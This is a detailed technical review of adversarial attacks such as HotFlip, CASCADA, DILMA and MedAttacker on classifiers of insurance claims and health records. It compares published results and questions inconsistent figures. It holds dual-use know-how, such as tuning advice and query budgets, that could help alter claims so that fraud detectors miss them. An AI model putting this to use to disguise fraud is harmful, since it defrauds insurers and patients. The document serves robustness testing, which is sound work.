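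Gumbel-softmax replaces the choice of the highest sum with a softmax over the sums. At a temperature of 1, the two codes receive weights of 0.24 and 0.76, and at 0.5 they receive 0.09 and 0.91. These weights change smoothly with the logits, so they have slopes. A mixture of two diagnoses is not a code, so the straight-through version, which DILMA uses, passes only the chosen code to the classifier, with a weight of 1. It uses the slopes of the smooth weights only in the backward pass.

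Temperature has a different effect in DILMA than in SamplingFool. Dividing the logits by 1.8 before adding the noise makes replacements more frequent, whereas dividing the sums afterwards changes only the slopes, because the highest sum remains the highest. A tester who implements DILMA should check where the code applies τ.

The straight-through gradient is also biased, so averaging it over more draws does not bring it to the true gradient. The true gradient depends on how much the loss differs between one whole code and another. The straight-through method estimates these differences by extending the slope of the loss at the drawn code in a straight line, much as HotFlip does. Wang and Bui (2026) explain in *Beyond ReinMax* that the basic straight-through estimator, at a temperature of 1, equals this first-order approximation on average.

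The approximation can even have the wrong sign. Suppose replacing code A with code B would lower the loss by 0.6. Along the line between their embeddings, however, the loss first rises with a slope of 0.4 and only later falls, reaching a slope of −1.6 at B. If the model draws A 88% of the time and B 12% of the time, the average slope is

0.88 × 0.4 + 0.12 × (−1.6) = 0.16

The positive slope suggests that B would raise the loss, so the update makes B less likely, although B is the better choice. DILMA adds Gumbel noise to this basic method, which changes the exact figures, but it still relies on slopes at the drawn code.

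A more recent estimator, ReinMax, uses the slopes at both codes. In this example their average is −0.6, which is exactly right because the curve is quadratic. But ReinMax is much noisier. When Wang and Bui trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and regenerate data, ReinMax's gradients had a standard deviation of 7.40, compared with 2.73 for the straight-through method. They propose two variants that reduce the noise but add some bias. They did not test the estimators in adversarial attacks, so any gain for DILMA would have to be measured.

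One unbiased alternative is the score-function estimator, which multiplies the loss of each sampled record by the gradient of that record's log probability. It requires only the value of the loss, so a tester who could query the target for scores would not need a substitute model. But Jang and colleagues point out that its variance grows with the number of dimensions. When they trained networks to complete images of handwritten digits, the score-function estimator reached a loss of 73.1, compared with 59.7 for straight-through Gumbel-softmax. Using it on records with thousands of possible codes at each position would probably take a very large number of queries.

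### Which weights change

The main text of the DILMA paper recommends updating only the last linear layer and the last transformer layer of the language model, but the settings listed for the medical data update only the linear layer, with a learning rate of 0.1. The model is small, with four layers.

Updating only the linear layer limits what the attack can do. This layer computes the logit of code b at position i as w_b · h_i, where h_i is a vector summarising the context and w_b is that code's weight vector. The context vectors stay as they were after pretraining, so the attack changes only how strongly the model favours each code in each kind of context.

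The model uses the same list w_b at every place in the record, so an update meant for one place also affects others. Suppose two places have context vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the attack adds (0.5, 0) to w_b to make code b more likely at the first. The logit for b rises by 0.5 at the first place and by 0.4 at the second. The model may then insert the same influential code twice.

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) avoids this by optimising a table of scores with one row per place in the record and one column per vocabulary entry. It again uses Gumbel-softmax, but has no language model weights to tune. For a heart failure record of 160 codes and a vocabulary of 8,692, the table would have 1,390,720 entries. Changing one row does not affect the others, but the table does not record which codes belong together, so that information has to come from elsewhere.

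### Choosing the final record

Like CASCADA, DILMA selects the successful candidate with the fewest edits as the final record, but it uses only the substitute classifier to determine success. An outsider could therefore prepare the altered record without querying the target.

This rule does not account for disagreement between the substitute and target classifiers. Suppose one candidate has a single edit and a true-class score of 0.49 from the substitute, while another has two edits and a score of 0.05. DILMA keeps the first, although its score is only just below the threshold of 0.5. A slightly different target may still classify that candidate correctly, and the second is more likely to fool both classifiers. A tester could require a score below, say, 0.3 before comparing the number of edits.

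### What the loss rewards

The loss that DILMA minimises is

L = β(1 − DL(x′, x))² − log(1 − C_y(x′))

The distance term is zero when the estimated distance is one edit, and it grows as the estimate moves away from one in either direction. The score term falls as the substitute becomes less confident in the true class. The constant β weights the distance term and is 5 for the medical data. The table assumes that the distance model counts the edits correctly.

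| Edits | Score for the true class | Distance term | Score term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 5 | 4.61 | 9.61 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 0.997 | 0 | 5.81 | 5.81 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 5 | 0.36 | 5.36 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.05 | 20.05 |

With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, an attack that makes one edit and leaves the true class's probability at 0.90 fails, while an attack that makes two edits and lowers it to 0.30 succeeds. But the failed attack has the lower loss, 2.30 compared with 5.36. NAD, DILMA's own measure, ranks the successful attack higher, 0.5 compared with 0.

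A second edit lowers the loss only if it multiplies 1 − C_y, the probability of the wrong class, by more than e^β, which is 148 for β = 5. A second edit that brings the probability of the true class down to 0.30 therefore lowers the loss only if the first edit left that probability above 0.995, as in the table's third row. If the first edit left it at 0.99, no second edit could lower the loss, because 1 − C_y could rise by a factor of 100 at most. Choosing β below 1.95 reverses the original comparison, giving the successful attack the lower loss. At β = 1, its loss is 1.36, while the failed attack's is still 2.30.

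The final selection partly corrects this. If the model draws the two-edit record that fools the classifier, DILMA keeps it over a one-edit record that doesn't. But the tuning makes the model draw such records less often. When DILMA fails at β = 5, the classifier may still be vulnerable to two edits, and a tester should repeat the attack with a lower β before calling it robust. Errors in the learned distance also have a noticeable effect. If the distance model estimates a single edit as 1.5, that adds 1.25 to the loss.

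DILMA's score term does have an advantage over CASCADA's, which is the substitute's score itself. The S-shaped function that produces the score is almost flat near 0 and 1, so the slope of CASCADA's term nearly vanishes when the substitute is confident. At a score of 0.99, the slope with respect to the substitute's raw output is 0.0099 for CASCADA's term and 0.99 for DILMA's, which is a hundred times as large.

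### Replacing codes without adding or deleting them

The language model outputs one code for each position in the input, so DILMA can replace codes but cannot add or delete any. A provider who can only add codes to a claim could not carry out its attacks. This suits a test that permits only replacements, because every code stays in its original visit and the visits keep their sizes and dates.

A tester can easily add further rules by setting the logit of a forbidden code to minus infinity, which reduces its probability to zero. Where a record holds 401.9, the tester could forbid every code except 401.9, 401.0 and 401.1. In another hospital's claims, the tester could forbid every code except the original at each position. This is more reliable than giving CASCADA's decoder a list of permitted operations, because the decoder may not follow the list.

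Additions are possible if the tester first creates places for them. In their work on bank transactions, Fursov, Morozov and colleagues appended new entries to the end of the sequence and had the language model choose them. On one of the age datasets, adding two transactions left 25% of predictions unchanged, compared with 29% for an average of 5.18 replacements. Choosing the two additions one after the other left only 12% unchanged. Additions were much less effective against loan-default predictions based on sequences that averaged 268 transactions, where six additions left 73% of predictions unchanged.

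For a medical claim, the new places would go in the current visit instead of at the end of a list. Deletions could use an empty symbol, like the one MedAttacker uses to count added and deleted codes as replacements. The language model would need training on records that contain this symbol to predict where an empty place is plausible.

Rules that apply to one place at a time do not prevent contradictions between places. The model computes the logits for all places together, but the attack then draws each code independently. Suppose a record lists type 2 diabetes, 250.00, at two visits, and the model gives 250.01, type 1, a probability of 0.1 at each. The attack changes exactly one code in 18% of draws and both in only 1%, so about 95% of the draws that change a diabetes code produce a record with both types. Drawing the codes one at a time and rerunning the model after each would reduce such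 contradictions but take longer.

### Cost and plausibility compared with CASCADA

CASCADA and DILMA each need a network that generates records, a substitute classifier and a distance model. Neither generator needs outcome labels. CASCADA's substitute and distance model work on the encoder's output, so both must be retrained if the encoder changes. DILMA's substitute and distance model take ordinary records, so a tester can replace the language model without retraining them, as long as the vocabulary stays the same.

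The time needed to attack a record is harder to compare. CASCADA's gradient steps pass only through the substitute and the distance model, and its slow decoder runs after the search ends. DILMA runs the language model at every iteration but needs no beam search, because the model scores all positions at once. If the attack updates only the last linear layer, the tester can avoid most of the computation by calculating the context vectors once and reusing them, since the input record and the lower layers do not change between iterations.

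Both methods should produce more natural records than HotFlip. On the insurance data, Fursov and colleagues measured a log perplexity of 4.28 for CASCADA's altered records and 6.75 for HotFlip's. This means that a language model assigned CASCADA's codes, on average, about 12 times the probability it assigned HotFlip's.

DILMA's loss has no term for plausibility, so the plausibility of its altered records depends on how far tuning moves the model from its pretrained state. The distance term is the same for a single edit that replaces a cough with a hip fracture as for one that replaces 401.9 with 401.1, and a high learning rate can quickly make an unlikely code probable. The tester could compute the replacement's probability under the original, untuned model and reject any record where it is very low. A separately trained model would give a fairer measure, because the attack's estimates of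 what is normal come from the untuned model.

### The 2021 version for text

The group published a revised DILMA in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers*. This paper dropped the medical and bank data and used only English text: news articles, requests to a dialogue system and two sets of film reviews. Its results therefore don't directly show how well the attack works on medical records. It tests a stronger target, the pretrained transformer RoBERTa, with an LSTM as the substitute.

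The meaning of "DILMA" also changed. In the 2021 experiments, "DILMA" minimises only the substitute's score, while "DILMA with DL" includes the distance term. A tester who compares published results needs to check which version each figure refers to. The new version samples its candidates at a chosen temperature, and an automatic search picks the settings with the highest NAD.

These are the target's accuracies before and after each attack:

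| Data | Before | SamplingFool | DILMA | DILMA with DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Dialogue requests | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Tuning the model lowered accuracy by 3 to 19 points more than sampling alone, depending on the data and the version of DILMA. On dialogue requests, sampling caused most of the drop, and it needs no gradient. Adding the distance term changed NAD little, raising it slightly on three datasets (from 0.190 to 0.208 on SST-2, for example) and lowering it slightly on the news articles. A test of DILMA on records should include SamplingFool with the same temperature, number of samples and selection rule, since only the difference between the two is due to the tuning.

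For the 2021 paper, crowd workers also labelled altered versions of 200 sampled SST-2 sentences for each of five attacks. Five workers saw each sentence, and the majority label was right for about 70% of them (70% for DILMA and 72% for HotFlip). The paper presents this as support for its attack but gives no figure for the original sentences, so it is unclear how many of the errors were due to the attacks.

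Some of the alterations changed the correct answer. In one of the paper's examples, DILMA turned "flat, misguided comedy" into "witty and misguide good comedy", so a classifier that then predicts a positive review is correct. DILMA's loss would equally reward replacing a diagnosis in a way that turned a low-risk patient's record into a high-risk patient's.

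## What the gradient and language-model attacks achieved on insurance records

The CASCADA and DILMA papers tested their attacks on classifiers trained to detect fraud in records from the same health insurer. In both experiments, HotFlip, which replaces one code at a time, affected the classifier more than the group's newer attacks did. But most of the changed predictions were probably for honest records that the classifier then labeled as fraud, which would not help a provider hide fraud.

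### The insurer's records and fraud labels

The data come from an earlier fraud-detection study, *Sequence embeddings help to identify fraudulent cases in healthcare insurance* (Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2019), which used 381,013 doctors' bills for outpatient care from a large international insurer. The bills list 3.3 million items, an average of 8.7 per bill, but most bills have fewer than five and the most common number is two. Each item is one of 2,205 treatments.

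The treatments appear only as anonymous identifiers, so an outside clinician cannot judge whether an altered bill makes medical sense. A tester can restrict replacements to treatments with similar meanings only crudely, by using the data's 17 broad treatment groups.

The label "fraudulent" means that the final amount of the bill was corrected, which, as Fursov and colleagues acknowledge, can happen for different reasons. Some of these bills probably contain honest mistakes. An attack that gets such a bill labelled "not fraudulent" hides something a clerk would have corrected, but not necessarily a crime. The correct amount can also depend on the price of each treatment and a multiplier for complications, which are missing from the input of a classifier that uses only treatment codes.

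The later papers describe the data differently. The CASCADA paper gives the same total, 381,013, as the number of patients, and describes each record as a history of visits. It puts the share of fraud at 1.5%, compared with about 2% in the 2019 paper. The DILMA paper's average length of 5.75 codes is well below the 8.7 items per bill. If each record is a single bill, the order of its codes means nothing, and the results are weak evidence about classifiers that read years of visits.

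Fraud is hard to predict from these bills. The best model in the 2019 paper, a neural network that combined treatment embeddings with details such as the patient's age, had a ROC AUC of 0.91. Its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.24, though random guessing would give about 0.02. No single treatment was a strong predictor of fraud, since the strongest correlation between a treatment's presence and the fraud label was 0.024.

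Fursov and colleagues also tried a simple attack in 2019. For each fraudulent bill, they tested 100 random treatments, one at a time, and added the one that changed the model's output most. This significantly lowered the models' ROC and precision-recall curves, with a larger drop for the neural network than for a model built from decision trees. Adding one random treatment to every record had only a small effect.

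This early attack is closer than either later experiment to what a dishonest provider could do, because it altered only fraudulent bills, only added codes and needed no gradient. However, its 100 queries per bill are more than a provider could make by filing claims. The paper shows the results as curves without giving numbers, so their size is difficult to compare with later results.

### HotFlip against whole-record search

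In the CASCADA paper, Fursov and colleagues attacked two fraud classifiers, a logistic regression and an LSTM. The attacks used a separate LSTM as the substitute, and each generated 100 candidates per record.

| Target | Attack | Accuracy drop | Edit distance (share of length) | ROC AUC drop | Log perplexity | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | HotFlip | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 6.75 | 0.372 |
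| Logistic regression | Random jumps | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 4.90 | 0.258 |
| Logistic regression | Monte Carlo | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 4.50 | 0.194 |
| Logistic regression | CASCADA | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 4.28 | 0.107 |
| LSTM | HotFlip | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 6.75 | 0.415 |
| LSTM | Random jumps | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 4.90 | 0.377 |
| LSTM | Monte Carlo | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 4.81 | 0.330 |
| LSTM | CASCADA | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 4.69 | 0.265 |

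HotFlip lowered accuracy the most with the fewest edits on both targets. For a record of 5.75 codes, its edit distances amount to about 2.7 edits against the logistic regression and 1.4 against the LSTM. CASCADA made slightly more edits and lowered accuracy much less, especially for the logistic regression.

CASCADA's gradient also helped less on the insurance records than on the bank customers' ages, where CASCADA clearly beat the Monte Carlo walk. On the insurance records, CASCADA had slightly less effect than the walk, though it needed fewer edits. One possible reason is that fraud is rare, so the substitute has few examples to learn from. Another is that the learned distance is off by about one edit on average for these short records.

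The logistic regression's ROC AUC was 0.88 before the attacks. HotFlip reduced it to about 0.10, so the classifier gave the honest record a higher fraud score than the fraudulent one in about 90% of pairs. CASCADA reduced it only to about 0.75, so the classifier still ranked most pairs correctly. Against the LSTM, random jumps reduced the ROC AUC more than HotFlip did but changed fewer predictions, so which attack appears stronger depends on the measure.

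CASCADA does best on log perplexity and, according to the paper's captions, works better when perplexity and accuracy are considered together. Its perplexity advantage over HotFlip is large, but its advantage over the Monte Carlo walk is only 0.12 in attacks on the LSTM and 0.22 in attacks on the logistic regression, and the walk lowered accuracy slightly more in both cases. The tables give no perplexity for the unaltered records, so they don't show how natural a value of 4.28 is.

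### Figures that do not fit together

Some of the perplexity values look doubtful. HotFlip's perplexity is 6.75 for both targets, although its edit distance is nearly twice as large for one as for the other. Random jumps have a perplexity of 4.90 for both, despite very different edit distances. Each attack's perplexities also match across targets on the bank data and the headlines. Two different sets of altered records would rarely agree to two decimal places every time, so the paper probably used one set of values in both tables.

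The NAD values for HotFlip are also too low to match the other columns. Under the CASCADA formula, each changed prediction earns at least 1 minus the edit distance as a share of length. Against the LSTM, accuracy fell by 0.96, so HotFlip must have changed at least 96% of the correct predictions. With an average edit distance of 0.25, NAD should be at least

0.96 − 0.25 = 0.71

but the table gives 0.415. For the logistic regression, the minimum is 0.46 and the table gives 0.372. At least one column must therefore follow a different definition from the printed one, or cover different records. HotFlip's lead doesn't depend on NAD, because it is ahead on both accuracy and edit distance, but a tester should not use these NAD values as a benchmark.

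### The language-model attacks

The second experiment in *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers* compared DILMA and SamplingFool with HotFlip and with two attacks, FGSM and DeepFool, that move embeddings and round them to codes. The target was a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, and the substitute was a convolutional network.

An appendix to *Differentiable language model adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models* (2020), a version of the paper with a slightly different title, reports the number of edits separately from the effect on the classifier. The last column of the table below is a rough estimate of the success rate, calculated by multiplying NAD by the average number of edits. The estimate would be exact if every successful attack had made the average number of edits.

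| Attack | NAD | Average edits | Fall in the true class's probability | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0.21 | 1.91 | 0.61 | 40% |
| DeepFool | 0.19 | 1.42 | 0.38 | 27% |
| FGSM | 0.17 | 1.42 | 0.34 | 24% |
| DILMA | 0.06 | 3.98 | 0.28 | 24% |
| SamplingFool | 0.01 | 1.28 | 0.04 | 1% |

DILMA's NAD is low mostly because it made so many edits. It may have changed about as many predictions as FGSM, but it made nearly three times as many edits. It made about four per record, and records average 5.75 codes, so little of the original was left. A variant with extra sampling lowered the true class's probability by 0.35, more than standard DILMA did, but made 4.06 edits.

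This is surprising, because DILMA's loss favours records with exactly one edit. SamplingFool, which draws from the language model without tuning it, made 1.28 edits on average, so the tuning probably caused most of the increase. The learning rate was ten times higher for the insurance data than for the text datasets, which may have moved the model too far. A distance model that underestimated the number of edits would also lead to more edits.

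DILMA did worse than HotFlip despite extensive tuning. The group searched 11,000 combinations of learning rates, loss weights, sample numbers, temperatures and sets of weights to update, and kept the one with the highest NAD for each dataset. HotFlip has no such settings. The appendix doesn't say whether the group used separate records for this search. If it used the records on which it reported results, DILMA's score of 0.06 is slightly inflated.

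These classifiers seem fairly insensitive to small changes that are not optimised to fool them. SamplingFool lowered the probability of the true class by only 0.04 on average, even though it keeps the most damaging of several plausible records. The 2019 result for adding one random treatment supports the same conclusion. This is reassuring about ordinary coding errors, although real errors may follow other patterns.

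The methods compare differently on other data. These are the appendix's results for the two bank datasets:

| Prediction | Attack | Average edits | Fall in the true class's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | HotFlip | 1.67 | 0.20 |
| Age | SamplingFool | 1.12 | 0.15 |
| Age | DILMA | 2.28 | 0.16 |
| Age | FGSM | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Gender | HotFlip | 1.01 | 0.48 |
| Gender | SamplingFool | 1.33 | 0.27 |
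| Gender | DILMA | 2.70 | 0.25 |
| Gender | FGSM | 1.00 | 0.42 |

On the age data, SamplingFool had almost four times the effect it had on insurance records, and slightly more effect per edit than HotFlip. FGSM failed because it seldom changed anything. It averaged 0.33 edits per record, so at least two-thirds of the records must have been unchanged, presumably because rounding restored the original codes. On the gender data, HotFlip and FGSM were again much more effective than SamplingFool.

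On text, the order reverses. *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers* reports an NAD of 0.023 for HotFlip and 0.190 for DILMA on the SST-2 film reviews. The target model was a large pretrained transformer, so either the data or the target could explain the reversal. A tester can't safely choose one attack from published rankings and should run at least one of each kind.

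HotFlip's results also differ sharply between the two insurance experiments. In the first, it changed at least 96% of the LSTM's correct predictions. In the second, its NAD of 0.21 and average of 1.91 edits mean that it changed at most 63% of the GRU's predictions, even if every failed attack left its record unaltered. The two recurrent targets probably don't differ enough to explain this. In the first experiment, the attack used the classifier's labels to choose among 100 candidates that HotFlip generated, which would be a large advantage if those labels came from the target.

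### Hidden fraud or false alarms

Neither experiment reports separate results for fraudulent and honest records, and this matters more than the ranking of the attacks. The accuracy of the classifiers in the DILMA experiment doesn't show how well they detect fraud, because a classifier that labeled every record honest would score 98.5%. The target classifier's accuracy of 0.99 could mean that it catches a third of the frauds with no false alarms or, since 98.5% rounds to 0.99, that it catches none.

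The substitute, at 0.98, may still have learned to rank records by risk. But if it learned little about fraud, its gradients are of little use for disguising a fraudulent record.

The DILMA paper averages its results over 10,000 adversarial examples. If these had the natural share of fraud, about 150 came from fraudulent records. Making the classifier label all 150 as honest, with one edit each, would contribute only 0.015 to NAD. HotFlip's NAD is 0.21, so at least 93% of it would have to come from honest records that the classifier newly labelled as fraud. For DILMA, the minimum would be 75%.

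SamplingFool's NAD of 0.01 is below 0.015, so it could come entirely from hidden fraud. In that case, SamplingFool would have hidden about two-thirds of the frauds with a single edit each, and a dishonest provider would prefer it to HotFlip. The NAD could equally come entirely from false alarms, and the published average would be the same.

These calculations assume that the attacked records had the natural share of fraud. The appendix doesn't give the class balance of the 10,000 examples, and the CASCADA paper doesn't explain how the attacked records were selected, but the CASCADA results make a balanced sample very unlikely. Accuracy must start at 0.92 or higher to fall by 0.92, and a classifier with a ROC AUC of 0.88 would be unlikely to reach that on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest records. If the scores of the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, its best possible accuracy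 on such a sample is about 0.80.

Under the same assumption, the logistic regression could start at 0.92 accuracy only if one class made up about nine-tenths of the sample or more. That class was almost certainly the honest one. Even with 10% fraud, hidden frauds could account for at most 10 of the 92 percentage points by which HotFlip lowered accuracy, and the other 82 or more would be false alarms.

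HotFlip's replacements may explain why false alarms were so easy to cause. Its high perplexity shows that it inserted codes that were improbable in context, and the logistic regression gives extra weight to rare codes. A rare treatment that appeared on a few corrected bills could therefore push an honest record over the threshold. That would be a weakness in a classifier that flags patients or providers for investigation, but it doesn't show that anyone could make a fraudulent record avoid detection.

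Some of the changed predictions may also reflect small changes in the score. CASCADA lowered the logistic regression's accuracy by 0.26, but the average probability of the true class fell by only 0.045. Even if the records with changed predictions accounted for the whole fall, their probabilities fell by only about 0.17 on average. A well-calibrated classifier would give a typical honest record a probability of about 0.98 of being honest, which a fall of 0.17 would lower to 0.81. The threshold for calling a record fraudulent was therefore probably well below 0.5, unless the training had placed ordinary records unusually close to it. A different threshold could change the success rate a lot.

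The ROC AUC figures don't separate the two kinds of error either. If an attack left every fraudulent record unchanged and raised the scores of all honest records above the fraudulent ones, the ROC AUC would fall to 0. The drop to 0.10 under HotFlip could therefore have happened without the attack hiding any fraud.

The data include enough fraudulent records to test them separately. About 5,700 records, or 1.5%, are labelled as fraud, so holding out a fifth of the data would provide more than 1,100 of them for testing.

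### Replications and later use

No independent replication of either insurance experiment appears to have been published by October 2026, and the group's later work moved to text and bank transactions. The ranking of attacks on insurance records therefore depends on one insurer's data and one research group. Fursov and colleagues published links to their datasets and code with the CASCADA paper. If those links still work, another group could rerun the attacks on the fraudulent records alone without obtaining new claims.

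## Attacks that query the model and respect visits and code categories

The attacks on insurance records mostly used gradients and could replace a code with a medically unrelated one. MedAttacker, which Ye and colleagues published as a preprint in 2021 and as a shorter conference paper in 2022, uses only the target model's scores and replaces a diagnosis only with another from the same category. SurvAttack (2024) applies similar limits to attacks on survival models. Neither method uses gradients, so their results help to show how much gradients help an attack.

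### How MedAttacker searches a record

MedAttacker chooses a visit, then a code within that visit, then a replacement for the code. It first estimates how much each visit matters by giving the target a growing part of the record. The contribution of visit t is

ξ_t = F([v₁, …, v_t]) − F([v₁, …, v_{t−1}])

where F is the target's score. Suppose the target gives an empty record a score of 0.10, and the score becomes 0.20, 0.25, 0.60 and 0.70 as four visits are added. The visits then contribute 0.10, 0.05, 0.35 and 0.10. Dividing each contribution by their sum turns them into probabilities, so MedAttacker starts by choosing visit 3 in 58% of its attempts.

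Within a visit, MedAttacker scores each code by how far the target's output falls when that code is deleted. If visit 3 has two codes with scores of 0.3 and 0.1, MedAttacker picks the first 75% of the time, which makes that code the most likely first edit overall, at 44%. A visit or code whose presence lowers the target's output gets a negative score, which cannot be used as a probability. Neither version of the paper explains how to handle this, so anyone who reimplements the attack has to choose a method.

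To replace a code, MedAttacker tries up to ten codes from the same category and keeps the one that changes the score most. The categories come from the Clinical Classifications Software, which groups ICD codes into broader clinical categories. If a category has more than ten candidates, MedAttacker draws ten at random, so an attack can fail even when a permitted replacement would have worked. The rule as printed always selects the code that raises the score most. This is right for a patient with a negative prediction, but a tester has to reverse the sign to turn a positive prediction negative.

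MedAttacker makes many attempts on the same record and uses reinforcement learning to make choices that led to high rewards more likely. The reward for an edit is the change in score it causes. Each choice also gets credit for the edits that follow, reduced by 5% per step. If the first edit does not change the score but the second moves it by 0.20, the first gets a credit of 0.19. This lets MedAttacker find pairs of edits that work only together, which a greedy search tends to miss. The learned probabilities apply to positions in one record, so MedAttacker has to start learning again for each patient.

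The attack probably takes many queries. Ye and colleagues set a parameter l to 500 without defining it. If l is the number of attempts, five edits with ten candidates each require up to 25,000 queries per patient.

### Success rates on insurance claims

Ye and colleagues ran MedAttacker on claims data for heart failure, kidney disease and dementia, with test sets of 1,848, 1,686 and 1,431 patients. Patients averaged 39 to 41 visits. The main experiment allowed at most five replacements and 20 visits. In the preprint, 20 is the number of visits the attacker can reach, but in the conference version it is the maximum number of visits in a test record. If the conference version is correct, the target model also receives only about half of a typical patient's history.

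The three targets were RETAIN, the recurrent network with attention weights; SAnD, a transformer; and HiTANet, a network that emphasizes the timing of visits. For comparison, Ye and colleagues adapted several text attacks by treating each visit as a sentence and each code as a word. The strongest of these was PWWS, which ranks words by their importance and by the effect of their best replacement. They also ran the white-box attack LAVA, but only against RETAIN, the target that LAVA's published code supported.

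| Attack | Target | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAttacker | HiTANet | 23.05% | 21.89% | 26.83% |
| MedAttacker | RETAIN | 8.98% | 8.84% | 14.68% |
| MedAttacker | SAnD | 3.46% | 12.93% | 4.40% |
| PWWS | HiTANet | 19.97% | 19.69% | 25.09% |
| PWWS | RETAIN | 8.77% | 9.13% | 14.26% |
| PWWS | SAnD | 2.81% | 14.18% | 5.38% |
| LAVA (white-box) | RETAIN | 12.34% | 10.85% | 11.39% |
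| Random edits | Average of all three | 0.99% | 1.25% | 1.21% |

These rates understate the share of correct predictions that changed, because Ye and colleagues divide the number of successes by the whole test set, including records that the target misclassified before the attack. They don't report the targets' original accuracy, so readers can't calculate that share from their results alone.

Some of the successful attacks must have produced false positives. A quarter of the patients in each dataset are positive. If the dementia test set has the same share, it contains about 358 positive patients, but MedAttacker changed 384 of HiTANet's correct predictions. At least 26 of those changes therefore made HiTANet label a patient without dementia as positive. The true number is probably higher, since HiTANet is unlikely to have identified every positive patient correctly before the attack.

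Random edits under the same limits rarely succeeded, so most of these predictions are stable when a few codes are changed at random to others in the same category. Against HiTANet on the heart failure data, MedAttacker succeeded 426 times and random edits succeeded 30 times. The random results are somewhat reassuring for a hospital worried about coding errors, although coders' mistakes are not random within a category.

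MedAttacker's advantage over PWWS is small. Across all nine combinations of target and dataset, MedAttacker had 2,049 successes and PWWS had 1,948. Nearly all the gain came from HiTANet, where MedAttacker had 119 more. It had five more against RETAIN and 23 fewer against SAnD. PWWS is the better choice for a first test because it doesn't learn from repeated attempts and its query count is modest. It needs about 935 queries to score every deletion and candidate replacement in a record of 85 codes, about the average for 20 visits in the heart failure data.

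The preprint also removed parts of MedAttacker one at a time, using HiTANet and the heart failure data.

| Version | Success rate | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 23.05% | – |
| Equal starting probabilities | 22.19% | 16 |
| No separate choice of visit | 20.83% | 41 |
| Random choice of replacement | 18.02% | 93 |

Trying the candidates and keeping the best one mattered most. The visit and code scores, the part designed for the time structure of records, added only 16 successes. No version kept the starting probabilities fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the learning helped or hundreds of random attempts would have done as well.

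Raising the attack's limit from five edits to 15 increased its success rate to 30.52%, and keeping five edits but raising the limit from 20 visits to 40 increased it to 31.33%. A tester who limits the number of edits but lets the attacker choose from the whole history may therefore give the attacker more power than intended, especially if the attacker is a provider who can change only its own claims.

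### What access to gradients added

LAVA and MedAttacker provide the most direct comparison of white-box and black-box attacks on coded visits. Against RETAIN, LAVA succeeded about 574 times across the three datasets and MedAttacker succeeded 525 times, so access to the model's internals produced about 9% more successes. LAVA was clearly better on heart failure and somewhat better on kidney disease, but MedAttacker was better on dementia.

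Ye and colleagues suggest that LAVA did worse than MedAttacker on dementia because the dataset is relatively small, which could make the gradients inaccurate. This explanation is unconvincing because a target model's gradient is exact however few records the model was trained on, though the gradient may poorly predict the effect of a whole replacement. The dementia dataset is also only 15% smaller than the kidney disease dataset, and LAVA's success rate was slightly higher on dementia. The ranking reversed because MedAttacker's rate rose from 8.84% on kidney disease to 14.68% on dementia.

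The paper also weakens the comparison by not saying whether LAVA had to choose replacements from the same categories as MedAttacker. If LAVA had more freedom, its lead on two datasets might come from that rather than from gradients. If LAVA's own rules were stricter, gradients might add more than 9%.

Bao and colleagues provide cleaner evidence because they changed only one part of the same attack. On health records, replacing FEAT's gradient shortlist with a random one left the success rate at 94% but required about 350 times as many queries. Because the rate was already so high, gradients had little room to improve it. They might help more where few edits work.

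The permitted edits probably affect the success rate more than access to gradients does. Bao and colleagues allowed up to six changes without restricting them by category, and even a full greedy search without gradients succeeded on 84% of records. MedAttacker's best rate was 26.83%, with five changes within a category. The rates are not strictly comparable because the datasets, targets and denominators differ. But Ebrahimi and colleagues saw a similar effect on text, where HotFlip rarely succeeded once each new word had to resemble the old one.

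### A heart failure prediction changed by three edits

One example in the conference version is a patient with six visits and 23 codes. HiTANet gave the original record a heart failure score of 0.70. MedAttacker replaced three codes, which lowered the score to 0.33 and made the prediction negative.

| Visit | Original code | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 305.00 alcohol abuse | 303.93 alcohol dependence, in remission |
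| 5 | 724.2 low back pain | 723.8 other syndromes of the neck region |
| 5 | 496 chronic airway obstruction | 491.8 other chronic bronchitis |

Ye and colleagues argue that the record still looks reasonable because each replacement comes from the same category as the code it replaces. But the three pairs are not equally close. Chronic bronchitis is a common form of chronic airway obstruction, so a coder could plausibly use either code for some patients. Low back pain and a neck disorder affect different parts of the body, but neither is very informative about the heart.

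The first replacement is the most doubtful. Heavy drinking can damage the heart muscle, so whether a patient still drinks may affect the true risk. The replacement also makes the record inconsistent. Visits 3 and 4 still list 305.00, a code for alcohol abuse without dependence, so the patient now appears to have recovered from dependence before those visits. MedAttacker checks the category of each replacement separately and has no rule against such conflicts between visits.

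The preprint describes all three original diagnoses as closely related to heart failure, which is hard to defend for low back pain. If changing the back pain code caused much of the fall in the score, HiTANet had learned something with no obvious medical basis, but if the fall came from changing the alcohol code, the new score may be partly justified. The paper gives only the total fall of 0.37, so readers cannot tell how much each change contributed.

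A tester can separate the effects of the three edits with six more queries. Applying none, some or all of the edits gives eight versions of the record, and the target has already scored two. Scoring the other six would show the effect of each edit alone and in each combination. Clinicians could then review the edits that mattered instead of judging the altered record as a whole.

### Do transformers resist attacks better?

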